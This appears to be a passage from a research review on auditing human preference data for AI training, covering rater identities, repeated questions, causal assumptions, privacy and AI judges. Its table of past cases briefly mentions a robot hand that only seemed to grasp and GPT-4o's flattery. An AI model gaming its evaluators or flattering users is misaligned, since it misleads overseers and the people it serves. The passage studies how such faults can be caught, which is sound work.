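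Zhang and colleagues don't list repeated questions among the dataset's features. Without repeated questions, an auditor can't measure how often people contradict themselves, which is the other half of Saravanan and colleagues' test. Having each rater answer one question a second time would have taken about 180 hours in total, at three minutes per repeat, and cost roughly $5,000 to $16,000. It would have added 1.5% to the typical rater's work.

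Developers can sometimes manage without rater identities if they already know how raters differ. In a toy problem, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two raters from comparisons that didn't record who made them, using a model that correctly assumed there were two. With thousands of real raters, nobody knows how many kinds of people there are, and linking each rater's answers helps to test a guess about the number.

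Identities don't help when the responses are all alike. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models everyday questions and sampled four responses at a time in the usual way. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values in one go, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

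They then trained models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on the usual responses beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on the varied responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data, not how people would rate the trained models.

### Variation that an auditor can't add later

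Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison as a small experiment. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. This makes it easier to see which assumptions a developer needs in order to predict choices in new situations, and how ordinary data collection breaks them:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the collector can do |
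|---|---|---|
| Who judges a pair is unrelated to what they prefer | Medical experts ask technical questions and also like technical answers | Assign prompts at random |
| Every mix of features appears | Complete answers are rarely short | Produce responses that separate the features |
| Every kind of rater sees every mix | Raters who check for harm write mostly harmful prompts | Give each group the other group's prompts |
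| The side of the screen doesn't matter | People favour the response on the left | Randomise the sides |

These assumptions are sufficient but not always necessary. Data from several different settings can sometimes make up for a missing one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the second assumption with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on data selected to vary how strongly the two scores were correlated, and tested the models on new examples.

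| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who checks only the middle column would see almost no problem. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63. Unlimited data would in principle separate the two features unless they were perfectly correlated, so the problem here is mostly a shortage of informative examples.

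Their other experiment used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added so that every pair had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They varied how often the rater's goal matched the prompt type. When it always matched, as in the original dataset, all three models scored below 55% on pairs where the two differed, even though the models were given the rater's goal. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched pairs. Better-designed models also helped, but only when the data included some of these pairs.

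Surface-feature tests can't replace this variation. They can show that raters choose longer answers more often, but if longer answers are always more complete, no analysis of the finished dataset can show which quality people wanted. Community Alignment has some of this variation. Researchers supplied some of its opening prompts, so a rater's interests couldn't shape those questions, but raters wrote every later prompt in a conversation.

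### Would it have caught the earlier faults?

| Earlier case | Step that would have caught it | Did the data exist at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions asked once | Repeat questions | No, someone had to interview the same people again |
| Average happiness from three answers | Report a range | Partly: the answers existed, but not evidence on how people space them |
| Goals inferred from behaviour | Search for goals that fit the same behaviour | None needed, and Ng and Russell did it at the start |
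| A candidate attribute's average effect read as what most voters prefer | Write the formulas | None needed |
| Sentences written for a given label (SNLI) | Partial-input test | Yes, from its release |
| The Moral Machine | Extra answer options | Partly: the website collected slider settings, which were unpublished until 2020 |
| Medical cost as a stand-in for illness | Second measure | Yes, in the same hospital's files |
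| Robot clips judged by total reward | Simulate raters who judge in other ways | None needed |
| Robot hand that only seemed to grasp | Second measure | Yes, the simulator tracked the object |
| Anonymous comparisons of AI responses | Search for two populations | None needed |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Second measure | Partly: expert testers had doubts, but no release test measured flattery |

In seven of the eleven cases, the auditor would have needed no new data, so a lack of data explains few of the delays.

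The table makes the audit look better than it is, because the steps come from these cases and were bound to fit them. Naming the right simulation is also easy once someone has published the answer. An auditor in 2017 could have simulated raters who judge a robot clip by how far it falls short of the best behaviour, but would first have had to think of that rule. Similarly, the hospital's files held the diagnoses, but someone had to think of comparing patients by race.

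The table doesn't count false alarms either. If an auditor tests 20 irrelevant surface features at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to matter. A fairer trial would give auditors a mix of sound datasets and datasets with planted faults, without telling them which is which, and count both the faults they find and the false alarms they raise.

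Most of the separate steps have some record of success, but the full sequence is only a proposal:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Write the formulas | Tested on candidate-choice surveys |
| Search for equivalent populations | Tested, with proofs for RLHF and for learning rewards from behaviour |
| Simulate raters | Tested, and common in psychology |
| Keep identities and repeat questions | Partly tested: small studies find unstable answers, but whether acting on them improves reward models is an open question |
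| Add answer options for a random subset | Tested for driverless cars; for AI training, mostly simulated |
| Partial-input and surface-feature tests | Tested on several datasets |
| Compare with a second measure | Tested on hospital software |
| Report a range | Tested on happiness research and Pew surveys |
| All eight in order | Proposed only |

### Privacy and price

Keeping a code for each rater creates a risk that someone will identify the rater. Raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons, and a few dozen explanations from one person may reveal a job, a religion or an illness, even if a code replaces the person's name.

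A developer can publish less and still allow some of the checks. Saravanan and colleagues' test only requires knowing that two answers came from the same person, and Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO also uses answers linked in pairs. A developer could therefore give each pair its own code without revealing which pairs came from the same rater. Studying one person's tastes across many prompts requires a longer record of that person's answers, which the developer could keep private and let outside auditors query under supervision.

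Some checks would require more sensitive records. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or fatigue may shift what raters reward. This is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. If most raters work under the same pressure, their answers could shift together, and averaging wouldn't remove the bias. A repeat test could also miss it if raters are equally tired both times. Available datasets often include timestamps but rarely workloads, breaks or what a rater read beforehand, and recording these would mean closer surveillance of people at work.

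The usual objection to repeating questions is the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every answer would be expensive, and recommend small sets of repeated items instead. No one knows how small these sets can be and still be useful. Each repeat also uses money that could have bought a judgment of a new prompt, which would probably improve a reward model more. That is a good reason to repeat 1% of questions rather than 20%, but not a strong reason to skip repeats entirely. Cost is a weaker objection to the steps that need no raters.

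### When the raters are AI models

AI models now do some of the rating, and asking them the same question repeatedly can make them look more consistent than they are. A model set to give its most likely answer will usually give the same rating each time, whether or not the rating is good. A more useful test is to reverse the order of the responses or reword the question and check whether the rating changes.

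Agreement between models can mislead too. *TaP* (2025) had people and AI models judge 300 pairs of responses. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, and AI models more than 90%. Agreement between people and models was around 80% and reached 90.33% in the best case, which *TaP* takes as evidence that the models reflect human preferences. That inference is reasonable for similar prompts, but models that learned from similar text may share mistakes, so ten models shouldn't be counted as ten independent raters.

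*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu, 2026) makes AI labels easier to inspect. A language model first classifies features of the prompt and responses, and written rules then turn those classifications into a preference. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored record without running the model again. Lyu points out that a reproducible label can still be wrong, because the model may have misclassified the text.

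Checking that requires human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two AI judges with nine human raters, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.967. When raters agree that closely, their inconsistency is unlikely to explain a large gap between their scores and an AI judge's. People agree much less on many questions about values, so a developer would need more raters and some repeated questions to interpret the same gap there.

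The formula for the target also needs to be rechecked, because an average over people's values refers to a particular population, such as a product's users. Copies of an AI model aren't a sample of that population, however many labels they produce. If the target is still what people value, the developer needs human answers to a random sample of the same questions, and needs to repeat this with a new sample whenever a new version of the model starts doing the rating.
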